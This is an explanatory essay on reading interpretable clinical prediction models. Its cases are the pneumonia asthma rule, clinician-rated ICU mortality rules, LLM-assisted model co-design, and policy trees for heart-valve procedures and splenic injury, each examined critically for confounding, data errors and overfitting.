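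Some curves revealed oddities in the records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, so Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered zero for every rate they considered normal.

Finding a bad term is easier than correcting it. Developers can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it gives patients with asthma an average risk, which *Interpretability, Then What?* calls a conservative edit because their risk should arguably be above average. But the records contain too few asthmatic patients who went without prompt care to estimate how far above. Retraining the model without the asthma variable could shift some of the false protective effect to wheezing, which is also in the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves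 rest on correlations and change when someone adds or removes a variable. The case is therefore good evidence that reading a model can uncover a dangerous rule, but much weaker evidence that the repaired model estimates the risk correctly.

### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

The pneumonia team came across the asthma rule more or less by luck. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-augmented machine learning*, turned this kind of discovery into a procedure. They used the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients treated at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, and predicted death in hospital from 17 variables such as age, blood pressure and urine output. They extracted the rules in three steps:

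1. An algorithm fitted a large number of small decision trees to the records.
2. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf became a rule, such as "older than 75, systolic pressure below 80, and coma score below 10". The coma score, properly the Glasgow Coma Scale, runs from 3 to 15, and a low score means that the patient barely responds. There were about 2,000 rules at this stage.
3. A regression gave each rule a weight, with a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful rules to zero. This left 126 rules.

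Each rule picks out a subgroup of patients. Fifteen hospital and intensive-care clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, viewed the subgroups one at a time on a website, which displayed typical values for the subgroup with those for the whole sample shown underneath. They rated how belonging to the subgroup would change a patient's risk of death, choosing from five answers that ranged from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They did not see the actual death rates. The 126 questions took them 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds a rule.

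An average answer on a five-point scale is not a death rate, so Gennatas and colleagues compared ranks instead. They ordered the rules from safest to most dangerous twice, once by the clinicians' average rating and once by how many patients in the subgroup had died. The disagreement over a rule is then

rank by actual death rate − rank by clinicians' rating.

One of the 126 rules scored −49, meaning that the clinicians thought these patients were in much more danger than the records suggested. A subgroup would get that score if, for example, it ranked 41st by death rate but the clinicians ranked it 90th.

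The clinicians' ratings were mostly sound. When Gennatas and colleagues divided the rules into five groups by rating, actual mortality rose steadily from the lowest group to the highest. They then investigated the rules where rating and mortality disagreed most, and discussed the top twelve, six in each direction.

### What the disagreements exposed

| Subgroups in dispute | Clinicians' rating against the records | What Gennatas and colleagues concluded |
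|---|---|---|
| Very low coma score, other readings fairly good | Higher risk | The database gave patients on breathing tubes the lowest score |
| High ratio of blood oxygen to inhaled oxygen | Lower risk | The ratio was acting as a sign of a breathing tube |
| Old age, other readings good | Higher risk | Clinicians overestimated the danger of age alone |
| High blood urea or bilirubin | Lower risk | Clinicians underestimated a known danger |

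The coma score was the miscoded variable. Staff can't properly assess how responsive a patient is when there is a tube in the windpipe, and the database gave such patients the lowest possible score. Very low scores therefore covered two groups with different death rates, 28% among patients who scored below 8 without a tube and 19% among patients with tubes. The second group was about five times as large, so a very low score looked less alarming in the records than clinicians know it to be. The team that maintains the database confirmed the miscoding. Other researchers had largely ignored it, although the database already had over ten thousand citations on Google Scholar.

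The disagreement over the oxygen ratio was harder to explain. A high ratio normally means that the lungs are working well, and the clinicians rated those patients as fairly safe, but the records showed that they died more often than that rating suggested. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the analysts had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Two of the disputed rules required a ratio above 336.67 or above 342.31. Both cut-offs are just above the filled-in value, so the rules excluded everyone whose ratio had not been measured, 94% of whom had no breathing tube. Most of the remaining patients did have one. Among patients above the lower cut-off, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

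The clinicians had judged the ratio as a measure of lung function, and they were right for patients without tubes. The algorithm was using it as a proxy for whether a patient had a tube. Tube status was the hidden confounder, because it affected both the measurements and the chance of death but was not among the 17 variables. When Gennatas and colleagues later extracted tube status, they could predict it from the other variables with 97% accuracy.

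The researchers attribute the remaining disputes over age, urea and bilirubin, which account for six of the twelve rules, to mistakes by the clinicians. Earlier studies linking high urea and bilirubin levels to death support this explanation for those two measures, but the researchers' conclusion about age seems less secure. If doctors admit only unusually fit people over 80 to intensive care, the records will understate how dangerous old age is for everyone else, and the clinicians may have been right.

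### Dropping the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues next tested whether the ratings could improve the model. They sorted the rules into bands by the size of the disagreement, removed the most disputed bands one after another, and measured performance on three sets of patients.

Removing rules made the model worse on patients held back from the original data. The asthma case would lead one to expect this, since those patients' records had the same miscoding and missing values. The second test set held the same patients after the database team had rebuilt the records, which changed some of the values, and the third held new patients from 2008 to 2012. Removing the most disputed rules improved the model on both of these sets, but keeping only the 53 least disputed rules made it worse again.

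The filtered models also needed less data, levelling off at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for models using every rule. With 6,400 training patients, the filtered models still had a significantly better AUC (p = 0.001). Filtering gave no such benefit when Gennatas and colleagues both trained and tested on the rebuilt database, so the clinicians' ratings helped mainly when the data changed between training and use.

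That help is useful because hospital data change, but it makes the method hard to tune. Gennatas and colleagues point out that if developers use patients from the same source as the training data to choose how many disputed rules to drop, the results will favor ignoring the clinicians. They recommend using separate data for this choice, ideally from other institutions, though all their own patients came from one hospital.

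### Why the check worked

The clinicians were estimating outcomes they see in their work. A doctor in intensive care treats many patients with low coma scores and learns how many of them die. She doesn't see how the same patients would have fared under a different treatment, so she is in a worse position to rate a tree that recommends one heart-valve procedure over another.

There were also fifteen of them, answering separately, and they did not know the death rates. One person's slip made little difference to the average, and nobody could adjust an answer to fit the data. Having many judges also makes it possible to measure how far they agree. In one form of the method, the penalty on a rule grows with

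size of the disagreement with the data ÷ standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings,

so that a rule suffers less when the clinicians are split among themselves. A single reviewer gives no such measure. But the fifteen all worked at one university, and may have shared some habits of thought.

Perhaps most important, Gennatas and colleagues investigated disagreements between the clinicians and the model. They wrote to the people who ran the database, looked for variables that the model lacked, and compared death rates with and without breathing tubes. If they had simply trusted the clinicians, they would have deleted the disputed rules and never learned about the coma score or had reason to think that the clinicians were wrong about urea.

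### What agreement can hide

A disagreement score can't detect an error that clinicians and records share. The pneumonia model's risk curve, which jumps at about age 86, may reflect such an error. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may, consciously or not, treat patients over 85 differently in a way that raises their risk, although they say the jump could also be an artefact. If the difference in treatment is the cause, clinicians would rate the risk of patients over 86 as high, the records would match, and the rule would pass, even though worse care was causing some of the deaths.

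In his 2022 slides, Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human, social or policy effects. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) uses the same type of readable curve to look for such jumps, because smoother models miss them. An investigator reading a model this way looks for shapes that biology would be unlikely to produce, whether or not the overall level of risk seems reasonable.

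Variable rankings alone can also make a faulty model look sensible. Gennatas and colleagues calculated variable importance for both a random forest predicting death and the clinicians' answers. The oxygen ratio ranked first in both. A clinician who saw only those rankings would have been reassured, but the forest was using the ratio to detect breathing tubes. The fault was visible only in the full rules, which included cut-offs and directions.

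### Editing and co-designing readable models

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that lets clinicians change an additive model, as well as read it, by redrawing its curves. The tool shows how each edit affects accuracy and what kinds of patients it affects, and it keeps a history in which doctors record their reasons. In the paper's example, doctors replace the jump in pneumonia risk with a gradual rise between ages 81 and 87, because that matches their knowledge of ageing. This edit would improve the model if the jump is noise, but if the jump reflects worse care after 85, the edit removes the evidence of it. A later reader could then use the recorded reasons to reconsider the change.

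In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) involved clinicians in inspecting a trained model that predicted which patients would return to intensive care. Few earlier studies had done this. More recent work involves clinicians earlier. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* uses an approach similar to that of Gennatas and colleagues for an intensive-care alarm. Regression cuts 3,198 rules to 389, and experts then help choose among them.

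The most detailed recent example is HACHI, which Feng, Kothari and colleagues developed in San Francisco and describe in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026). An AI agent built on a large language model reads clinical notes and proposes yes/no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. A simple additive model combines the answers. Clinicians and data scientists then review the questions, their weights and the cases the model got wrong, spend an hour or two agreeing on changes, and run the agent again.

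Their first task was to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury, using data from 400 children who did and 400 who did not. The first model reached an AUC of 0.92 with five questions, which surprised the team. One question was whether the child had a "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn only from the scan that the model was supposed to help them decide whether to order. Many of the children had arrived from another hospital with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another question was whether the note mentioned the coma scale at all, which depends more on how the doctor writes notes than on the child's condition. The team removed children who already had scan results, leaving 304 with a brain injury, and told the agent to ask only about the patient. As with asthma, correcting the model lowered its score, in this case slightly, to an AUC of 0.90.

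Two rounds later the team calculated performance separately for each hospital campus and found that the model worked much better at one (0.93) than at the other (0.71). Reading the five questions would not have revealed this. Giving the campuses equal weight raised the lower figure to 0.80 and left the higher one unchanged.

In a second task, predicting kidney injury after surgery, the clinicians noticed that the agent had considered only the patient's characteristics, although the type of operation often matters more. After the team included surgical factors and suggested some of its own, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. It rose to 0.73 after they asked for more precise definitions, but on patients from a later period that last change made no real difference (0.77 before and 0.76 after).

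It is hard to say how much the clinicians contributed to this improvement. Feng and colleagues found that letting the agent search for longer on its own did not significantly help, which suggests that the feedback mattered. But they did not compare several teams, and they say that a different team might have reached different results. Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, who are members of the project, also acknowledge in *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026) that the benefit of such involvement remains difficult to measure. The models have so far been tested only on past records, and HospiMedica's *AI Framework Helps Clinicians Create Trustworthy Risk Prediction Tools* (2026) reports that tests in real clinical settings come next.

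One of HACHI's changes is more concerning. In the second round, a normal coma score appeared to raise a child's risk. The team then required each question's weight to point in the direction the language model expected on clinical grounds. The odd weight may not have been an error, since a weight in such a model describes the effect of one answer with the others held fixed, and it can change sign when the questions overlap. But it could also have been another sign of trouble in the data, and clinicians will not see future signs of this kind if the software rejects every weight that points in an unexpected direction.

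*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and has a language model review each proposed rule. The language model checks whether the direction of risk makes clinical sense and whether the cut-offs are physiologically reasonable, then labels the rule plausible or implausible, with a brief reason. This review would presumably have rejected the asthma rule. But the pneumonia team learned why their data were misleading by taking that rule to the doctors, and an automatic filter would have removed it before anyone asked about it.

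## A policy tree for choosing a heart-valve procedure

Clinicians could check the asthma and coma-score rules against deaths they had seen, but experience is a poorer guide to a policy tree's advice. The heart-valve tree that Stoumpou and colleagues published in December 2025 is a useful example because their paper gives enough detail to count the deaths in each leaf.

The patients had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors can replace the valve in open surgery or by transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), in which they thread a folded valve through an artery and open it inside the old one. All the patients were at fairly low risk from surgery, so both procedures were realistic options. The tree is meant to recommend whichever procedure gives the lower risk of death within five years.

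### Making the two groups comparable

Of 1,352 patients at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, the team kept only the 372 who had measurements from a CT scan of the heart and aorta. Within five years, 5.3% of the 151 surgical patients and 12.7% of the 221 TAVR patients had died. The TAVR patients were generally older and sicker to begin with, so much of this gap is probably confounding by indication. *Transcatheter Versus Mechanical and Bioprosthetic Surgical Aortic Valve Replacement* reports a similar raw gap in patients under 75, with 4.1% dying after surgery and 12.2% after TAVR. After weighting to make the groups comparable, the figures were 7.5% and 6.4%, and the difference was not significant.

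Stoumpou and colleagues grouped their patients into bands by a standard surgical risk score, then paired surgical patients with similar TAVR patients in the same band. This left 118 pairs, with eight deaths after surgery (6.8%) and ten after TAVR (8.5%). The pairing removed 18 of the original 36 deaths, and all 18 were after TAVR. It also left 17 of the 39 recorded characteristics less balanced than before.

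To adjust for the remaining differences, the team gave extra weight to surgical patients who had died and to TAVR patients who had survived. The idea comes from Bertsimas, Koulouras and Margonis (2023), in *The R.O.A.D. to precision medicine*, who studied a drug that helps prevent certain digestive-tract tumours from returning after surgery. In their records, recurrences were more common among patients who took the drug. Since the drug does not cause recurrences, this was confounding by indication, partly for reasons that nobody recorded. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore raised the weight of treated patients who did well, to bring the two groups' average predicted risks into line.

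That reasoning is weaker for heart valves. Nobody knew in advance that surgery and TAVR were equally safe over five years, and a real difference between them would look the same as leftover confounding. The size of the weight is also a little odd, because a weight of about 1.13 applied directly to the 18 deaths makes the two death rates equal. The team's weight of 1.8 makes them 11.6% after surgery and 4.9% after TAVR, reversing the original difference. The effect on the models' predictions may have been smaller. But the team chose 1.8 because it produced the tree they preferred, so the choice is not evidence of how much confounding was left.

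### Fitting the tree

The next step was to train two survival forests, one on the 118 surgical patients and the other on the 118 TAVR patients. A survival forest is a random forest that estimates the chance of dying by a given time and allows for some patients having shorter follow-up than others. Running both forests on every patient produced a predicted risk of death under each procedure.

The team found that separate forests produced larger differences between a patient's two predicted risks than a single forest did. They considered this an advantage because it gave the tree clearer patterns to split on. But each forest's training data included only eight or ten deaths, so the larger differences could come from real variation in who benefits or from different errors in the two forests.

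The algorithm then looks for the tree that minimises

Σᵢ Σₜ 1{τ(xᵢ) = t} × Γᵢₜ

Here xᵢ stands for the recorded characteristics of patient i, τ for the policy, and t for a procedure. Γᵢₜ is the patient's predicted risk of death within five years under that procedure. The term in front of it is 1 if the policy assigns the procedure to the patient and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up each patient's predicted risk under the procedure the policy assigns.

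Four invented patients show how this leads to a split:

| Patient | Base of the aorta | Heart's pumping | Predicted risk with surgery | Predicted risk with TAVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Narrow | Normal | 4% | 9% |
| Finn | Narrow | Weak | 8% | 7% |
| Gita | Wide | Normal | 8% | 6% |
| Hugo | Wide | Weak | 12% | 7% |

The risks add up to 32 if everyone has surgery and 29 if everyone has TAVR. Splitting on aortic width, with surgery for narrow aortas and TAVR for wide ones, lowers the total to 25. Splitting on pumping strength, with surgery for normal hearts and TAVR for weak ones, gives 26, so the algorithm chooses width. Finn would do slightly better with TAVR, but he shares a leaf with Eva, and each leaf has only one treatment. Choosing separately for each patient would give 24, so the readable rule adds one point of risk here.

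Real data offer far more possible splits. *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact search that tries every first split, finds the best smaller tree on each side, and keeps the combination with the best total. Greedy methods choose the first split that looks best on its own, so they can miss the best tree. The software in the valve study starts from a whole tree and improves one split at a time until no change helps.

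A better search finds the tree that best fits the forests' risk estimates, including their errors, but it does not make those estimates more accurate. Cussens and colleagues fit their trees to doubly robust estimates, which also use a model of who was likely to receive each treatment, whereas the valve team used the forests' predictions directly.

### The splits and their clinical reading

The finished tree has four splits and five leaves. It uses two scan measurements, one ultrasound measurement and one blood test.

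| Variable | What it measures | How the team reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Annulus diameter | The ring in which the valve sits | Small favours surgery |
| Sinus of Valsalva diameter | The base of the aorta, where the heart's own arteries begin | Narrow favours surgery, wide favours TAVR |
| Total albumin | A blood protein that is often low in frail people | Low favours TAVR |
| Left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) | The share of blood the main chamber pumps out with each beat | Low favours TAVR |

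A cardiologist would probably find most of this sensible. The tree's use of the sinus measurement has a clear physical explanation, because a new valve opened inside a narrow sinus is more likely to block the arteries that feed the heart. Sparing frail patients an open operation also seems natural.

The support for the other readings is more mixed. Stoumpou and colleagues cite evidence that TAVR may lead to more long-term cardiovascular deaths when the annulus is small, but they also cite a randomised trial that found similar outcomes in such patients. They also mention that these patients have fewer bleeding complications after TAVR. If the tree had recommended TAVR for small annuli, the bleeding finding could have supported that recommendation just as well. One of the two papers they cite on albumin and LVEF concerns patients whose stenosis was not severe.

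The team's two prose summaries of the tree also differ slightly. The abstract describes TAVR as favoured for frail or low-LVEF patients with a larger sinus, while the discussion lists a larger sinus as a separate reason to favour TAVR. The two summaries might give different advice for a frail patient with a narrow sinus, so a clinician would have to check the tree itself.

### Eighteen deaths in five leaves

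For each leaf, Stoumpou and colleagues report how many patients had each procedure and what percentage of them died. Multiplying these gives the number of deaths. The leaves below keep the paper's numbering, and some numbers are missing because they belong to splits. The last column estimates how many patients would have died if everyone in the leaf had received the recommended procedure.

| Leaf | Recommendation | Deaths after surgery | Deaths after TAVR | Estimated deaths under the tree |
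|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Surgery | 0 of 18 | 2 of 16 | 0 |
| 5 | TAVR | 1 of 16 | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| 7 | TAVR | 1 of 9 | 0 of 14 | 0 |
| 8 | Surgery | 1 of 47 | 5 of 49 | 2.0 |
| 9 | TAVR | 5 of 28 | 3 of 30 | 5.8 |
| All | | 8 of 118 | 10 of 118 | 7.8 |

The team points out that the recommended procedure had the lower observed mortality in every leaf. In each of leaves 5 and 7, if the one surgical patient who died had lived, there would have been no difference between the procedures. The gap is largest in leaf 8, but by Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce one at least as wide about one time in five.

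The percentages also divide the deaths by all the patients in a leaf, which apparently counts patients as survivors even if they were followed for less than five years. The patients had their procedures between September 2016 and June 2023, and the death records stop in May 2024, so nobody treated after May 2019 had a full five years of follow-up. Counting these patients as survivors would make whichever procedure doctors had used more recently look safer. In the cohort of patients under 75, median follow-up was 42 months after TAVR and 76 months after surgery. The survival forests account for differences in follow-up, but the leaf percentages do not appear to.

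### Scoring the tree on its own training data

Stoumpou and colleagues report that the tree would cut mortality at Hartford by 55%, using a method that they describe as model-free. They used the actual outcome for patients who had received the recommended procedure, and for everyone else the average outcome of patients in the same leaf who had received it. In leaf 8, where the tree recommends surgery, one of the 47 surgical patients died. Applying that death rate to the 49 TAVR patients turns their five deaths into about one, for a total of about two in the leaf. Repeating this for every leaf reduces the 18 deaths to 7.8, an improvement of 56%. The small difference from the published figure may come from resampling.

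The forests were trained on the same 18 deaths, which had therefore already influenced the splits and the recommendations. Suppose the two procedures were equally good and the two groups in each leaf were the same size, so that each death was equally likely to follow either procedure. Keeping the five leaves and labelling each with whichever procedure happened to have fewer deaths would still give an average improvement of about 39% by this method. In a leaf with a single death, for example, the other procedure always has none. Searching for good places to split would probably raise the figure further. An estimate of 55% is therefore much less surprising than it sounds.

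The team's other estimate uses the forests' predicted risks instead of observed deaths. On this measure, the tree reduces five-year mortality at Hartford by 20.2% (95% confidence interval 16.5% to 23.5%), while giving everyone surgery raises it by 1.0% and giving everyone TAVR lowers it by 1.4%. The 20.2% reduction is more modest, equivalent to fewer than four of the 18 deaths. But the fitting algorithm chose the tree to minimise risks predicted by forests trained on the same patients, so the tree was almost bound to score well. The interval is also very narrow for a study with so few deaths, and it probably leaves out the uncertainty in the forests and in the choice of tree.

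### The second hospital

A test on new patients avoids this circularity, and the team ran one on 305 patients from St. Vincent's Hospital, also in Connecticut. That hospital's data had no CT measurements, so the team filled in the annulus and sinus diameters by a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the Hartford patients most similar in other respects and uses their values. Two of the tree's four variables were therefore estimates for every patient at St. Vincent's. If the software displayed one of these patients' paths through the tree, it would show the rule correctly but might still put the patient in the wrong leaf. Values estimated this way also tend to cluster around the average, which may partly explain why 62% of the St. Vincent's patients ended up in leaf 8, compared with 41% at Hartford.

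Only 36 of the 305 patients had surgery. Leaf 2 contained one surgical patient, and leaf 5 contained three patients in all, none of whom died. In leaf 7, where the tree recommends TAVR, 14 of the 60 TAVR patients died and neither of the two surgical patients did. The team acknowledges this exception and attributes it to the imbalance between the groups.

The reported improvement at St. Vincent's is 13.8% using the forests and 43% using the leaves. The forests are still those from Hartford, so the 13.8% shows that the tree and the forests continue to agree on new patients, but it is little evidence that either is right. The 43% is hard to reproduce. Using the death rates in St. Vincent's own leaves gives 34%, while using Hartford's gives 44%, so the calculation may have used outcomes from the training data. The 34% is also fragile, because most of it comes from replacing the outcomes of 165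 TAVR patients in leaf 8 with the death rate of 23 surgical patients, one of whom died. If two of the 23 had died, the improvement would have been 16%.

The team also measures what it calls sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients who died for whom the tree recommends the other procedure, and specificity is the share of survivors for whom it recommends the procedure they had. High sensitivity is encouraging only if the other procedure would have saved those patients, which nobody knows. If a rule's advice were unrelated to outcomes, its sensitivity and specificity would add up to about 100%. The total was 130% at Hartford but 93% at St. Vincent's.

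At St. Vincent's, 15% of patients whose treatment agreed with the tree's advice died, compared with 12% of those whose treatment did not. These figures make it hard to describe the tree as validated at a second hospital. They don't show that the tree is harmful, because sicker patients at St. Vincent's tended to have TAVR and the team did no matching there.

### Different trees from nearly the same data

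The invented patients also show how easily a tree can change. Suppose one surgical patient who resembled Gita had lived, lowering Gita's predicted risk with surgery from 8% to 6%. The split on the width of the aorta still gives a total of 25, but the split on pumping strength now gives 24 and replaces it. Finn's recommendation changes from surgery to TAVR, and Gita's from TAVR to surgery. A small change in one number reverses the advice for half the patients, though neither tree is much better than the other.

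This is a familiar problem with decision trees. Leo Breiman, who helped develop the standard way of fitting them, wrote in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could give him a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with nearly equal accuracy, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In the valve study, 2–3% of the data would be five to seven patients. Exact search does not remove the problem, since the best tree may score only slightly better than a very different one.

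A developer can measure the instability by repeating the whole procedure, from matching to the final tree, on many random resamples of the patients, and counting how often each variable appears and how often each patient's recommendation changes. The finished tree shows only definite cut-offs, so a clinician reading it cannot tell whether the albumin split would appear in nine resamples out of ten or in two.

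### Choosing a tree because it looks plausible

Stoumpou and colleagues trained candidate trees, varying how complex the trees could be and how much extra weight certain patients received. They chose the one with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity at Hartford that also maintained "clinical plausibility and treatment balance". Clinicians gave feedback while the team interpreted the model. The paper then presents the tree's agreement with clinical observations as a finding in its favour.

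Medical knowledge is a reasonable way to choose between trees that fit equally well. In the intensive-care study by Gennatas and colleagues, dropping the rules that clinicians disputed most made the model work better on later patients. But if a tree was chosen because it agreed with medical knowledge, that agreement shouldn't be counted again as evidence that the tree is right.

Suppose a sound tree has an 80% chance of looking plausible to cardiologists, and a tree fitted to noise has a 30% chance. If the team fits only one tree and it looks plausible, that is moderately good evidence that the tree is sound, because a sound tree is 2.7 times as likely as a noisy one to pass. Now suppose the team fits ten trees and presents a plausible one. Even if all ten are noise, at least one has a 97% chance of passing, assuming each passes or fails independently. A reader therefore learns almost nothing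 from the plausibility of the tree they present. Real candidate trees are fitted to the same patients and so resemble one another, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

The team also finds it reassuring that doctors had often used the recommended procedure in every leaf. This is partly because the matching kept equal numbers of surgical and TAVR patients.

### Randomised trials of the two procedures

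Randomised trials provide a check that does not depend on the Hartford records. PARTNER 3 randomised 1,000 low-risk patients to TAVR or surgery. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Placement of Aortic Transcatheter Valves 3* (2019), a summary updated in October 2025, 10.0% of the TAVR group and 8.2% of the surgical group had died within five years, which was not a significant difference. Within seven years, the figures were 19.5% and 16.8%.

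The American College of Cardiology's *Evolut Low Risk* (2025) reports on a second trial, which randomised 1,414 patients and found comparable rates of death or disabling stroke at five years. The College's *EVOLUT LOW RISK* (2026) gives six-year rates of 23.3% after TAVR and 20.4% after surgery. The difference was again not significant, though more TAVR patients needed a further procedure on the valve. *Mid-term Outcomes of Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement vs. Surgical Aortic Valve Replacement* pools six trials with 6,444 patients at low to moderate risk. It finds no overall difference in mortality, but in a subgroup analysis death at five years was 28% more likely after TAVR.

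These results fit one part of the valve study, where the forests also estimated that giving everyone the same procedure would make little difference either way. The extra weights partly produced this agreement by pushing the two procedures' estimates towards each other. So the tree's benefit depends on surgery being clearly better for some patients and TAVR for others, with differences that nearly cancel out on average.

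The trials do not rule this out. PARTNER 3 found the same advantage for TAVR in all its planned subgroups, but that was for a combined measure of death, stroke and rehospitalisation at one year. It also excluded frail patients, patients with an LVEF below 30%, and those whose anatomy made complications more likely. These patients are among those for whom the tree's advice is most distinctive, and a cardiologist reading the splits has little trial evidence on them to compare it with.

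The tree also accounts for only one outcome, death within five years, as Stoumpou and colleagues acknowledge. In PARTNER 3, 39.5% of surgical patients developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, within 30 days, compared with 5.0% of TAVR patients. Surgical patients also stayed in hospital for seven days instead of three. A patient in leaf 8 could accept all the tree's estimates and still reasonably prefer TAVR.

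The same trials could test the tree more directly if they recorded the scan measurements and albumin. Investigators could then sort the trial patients into the tree's five leaves and compare surgery with TAVR within each leaf. PARTNER 3 alone had roughly 90 deaths by five years, about five times as many as among the matched Hartford patients, and none of those deaths were used to choose the tree's splits.

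## A tree for splenic injury that contradicts the guideline

The heart-valve tree mostly agreed with what cardiologists already believed. For the patients in most danger, the trees that Panossian and colleagues published for splenic injury often contradict established practice, recommending a radiological procedure where guidelines call for immediate surgery. Any trauma surgeon who reads them will notice this, but it is much harder to say what she should conclude from it.

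### Three treatments and two trees

The spleen lies under the lower left ribs and helps the body fight infection. It can bleed heavily if a car crash or a fall tears it. Doctors may observe the patient without any procedure on the spleen, or a surgeon may remove it (splenectomy). The third option is angioembolisation (embolisation for short), in which a radiologist threads a thin tube into the splenic artery and blocks the artery, usually with metal coils. This reduces the bleeding and usually saves the spleen.

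Panossian and colleagues used the records of 54,345 adults from an American trauma database covering more than 800 hospitals, the same one Bokenkamp and colleagues used for their aortic balloon tree. Of these patients, 83.8% were observed, 13.1% had a splenectomy and 3.1% had embolisation. In-hospital mortality was 6.5% with observation, 20.0% with splenectomy and 9.4% with embolisation.

The team fitted one tree for patients who arrived with a systolic pressure below 70 mmHg and another for everyone else. Both trees use the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic pressure and tends to rise as a patient loses blood. The tree for pressures below 70 is:

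- Is the shock index 1.551 or higher?
  - No: embolise.
  - Yes: did the patient receive red blood cells within an hour of arrival?
    - No: embolise.
    - Yes: remove the spleen.

The tree for pressures of 70 or above begins with the grade of the injury, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Is the injury grade 4 or 5?
  - Yes: embolise.
  - No: is the shock index 1.181 or higher?
    - No: observe.
    - Yes: embolise.

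| Systolic pressure on arrival | Patients | Observed mortality | Predicted mortality under the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mmHg | 1,366 | 36.46% | 18.4% |
| 70 mmHg or above | 52,217 | 7.60% | 4.97% |

Following the first tree would change practice substantially. Of the 1,366 patients with a pressure below 70, 88 (6%) had embolisation, 486 had splenectomy and 792 had observation. Under the tree, 74% of them would have embolisation and none would have observation.

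The scoring was more careful than in the heart-valve study. Panossian and colleagues trained the trees on half of the patients and scored them on the other half, using counterfactual estimates fitted separately for each half. But both halves came from the same hospitals, where the same doctors chose treatments for the same reasons, so a bias from those choices would appear in both.

Reading the first tree also reveals a practical problem with the split on transfusion within an hour, because a surgeon can't yet answer "no" ten minutes after the patient arrives. The answer also depends on how sick the patient looked to the team, so this split probably brings some of the doctors' own judgement into the rule.

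### What counts as unstable

EAST's *Splenic Injury, Blunt, Selective Nonoperative Management of* (2012), a guideline from an American association of trauma surgeons, gives its highest level of recommendation to urgent surgery for haemodynamically unstable patients, roughly those whose circulation is failing. *Splenic trauma* (Coccolini, Montori and colleagues, 2017), the international guideline that the tree study cites, also recommends surgery for unstable patients. It reserves embolisation for stable patients and "rapid responders", whose circulation recovers quickly with treatment. George Velmahos, a trauma surgeon, is an author of both the international guideline and the tree study.

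A single blood pressure reading on arrival is not enough to tell whether a patient is unstable. Coccolini and colleagues say that low pressure before the patient receives fluids or blood does not absolutely rule out treatment without surgery. They count a patient as unstable if the circulation improves and then fails again, or if it never recovers enough for a radiological procedure. Queensland Health's *Blunt splenic injury (adult)* (2024) separates patients who respond to fluids from those who respond briefly and those who don't respond at all. It is somewhat more permissive than the international guideline, since it allows doctors to consider treating brief responders without surgery.

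The conflict is therefore less direct than it first appears. If a patient arrives with a blood pressure of 62 and it rises to 105 after two units of blood and stays there, the guidelines may allow the embolisation that the tree recommends. If it stays at 62, the guidelines call for surgery, but the tree may still recommend embolisation. The second tree can also conflict with the guidelines. It recommends embolisation for milder injuries when the shock index is 1.181 or higher, but Coccolini and colleagues list an index above 1 among the signs of instability.

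### The doubly robust estimate

Panossian and colleagues estimated the counterfactual outcomes by a doubly robust method. Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020), in *Optimal Policy Trees*, who developed the kind of tree used here, describe three steps:

1. A model estimates each patient's probability of receiving each treatment, from the recorded characteristics.
2. Other models predict each patient's outcome under each treatment, as in the heart-valve study.
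3. A formula combines the two.

For a patient who received the treatment in question, the formula is

estimated risk = predicted risk + (actual outcome − predicted risk) ÷ probability of receiving the treatment.

The actual outcome is 1 if the patient died and 0 if they survived. For a patient who received a different treatment, the estimate is just the predicted risk. The fraction corrects the prediction models when they are wrong and gives extra weight to patients who received an unlikely treatment.

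The method is "doubly robust" because its estimate of a policy's value is accurate if either the treatment probabilities or the outcome predictions are accurate. This is an advantage over relying on the outcome predictions alone. But both models use only the recorded characteristics, so both can be wrong if doctors had unrecorded reasons for choosing embolisation that also affected survival.

### Twenty-one patients

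In the first tree, the leaf for patients with a shock index below 1.551 held 273 training patients. Only 21 of them had embolisation, and 14% of those died, which must be three deaths. The average probability of embolisation in this leaf was 21 ÷ 273, or about 7.7%, and at that probability the correction term counts each embolised patient about 13 times.

Suppose the outcome model had predicted a 25% risk of death with embolisation for everyone in this leaf. The formula then gives each embolised patient who survived an estimated risk of

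25% + (0% − 25%) × 13 = −300%,

and each one who died an estimated risk of 25% + (100% − 25%) × 13 = 1,000%. These numbers make no sense for a single patient, but they work as an average. Over all 273 patients, the estimate comes to 39 deaths, or 14.3%, the same as the observed rate among the 21. The correction has replaced the model's prediction with what happened to those few people.

If one more of the 21 patients had died, the estimate for the whole leaf would have risen from 14.3% to 19.0%, or from 39 deaths to 52. The 95% confidence interval for three deaths among 21 patients runs from about 3% to 36%, without accounting for confounding. In the actual study, the probabilities and predictions varied between patients, so the weights would have too, and some patients may have counted for many more than 13 patients.

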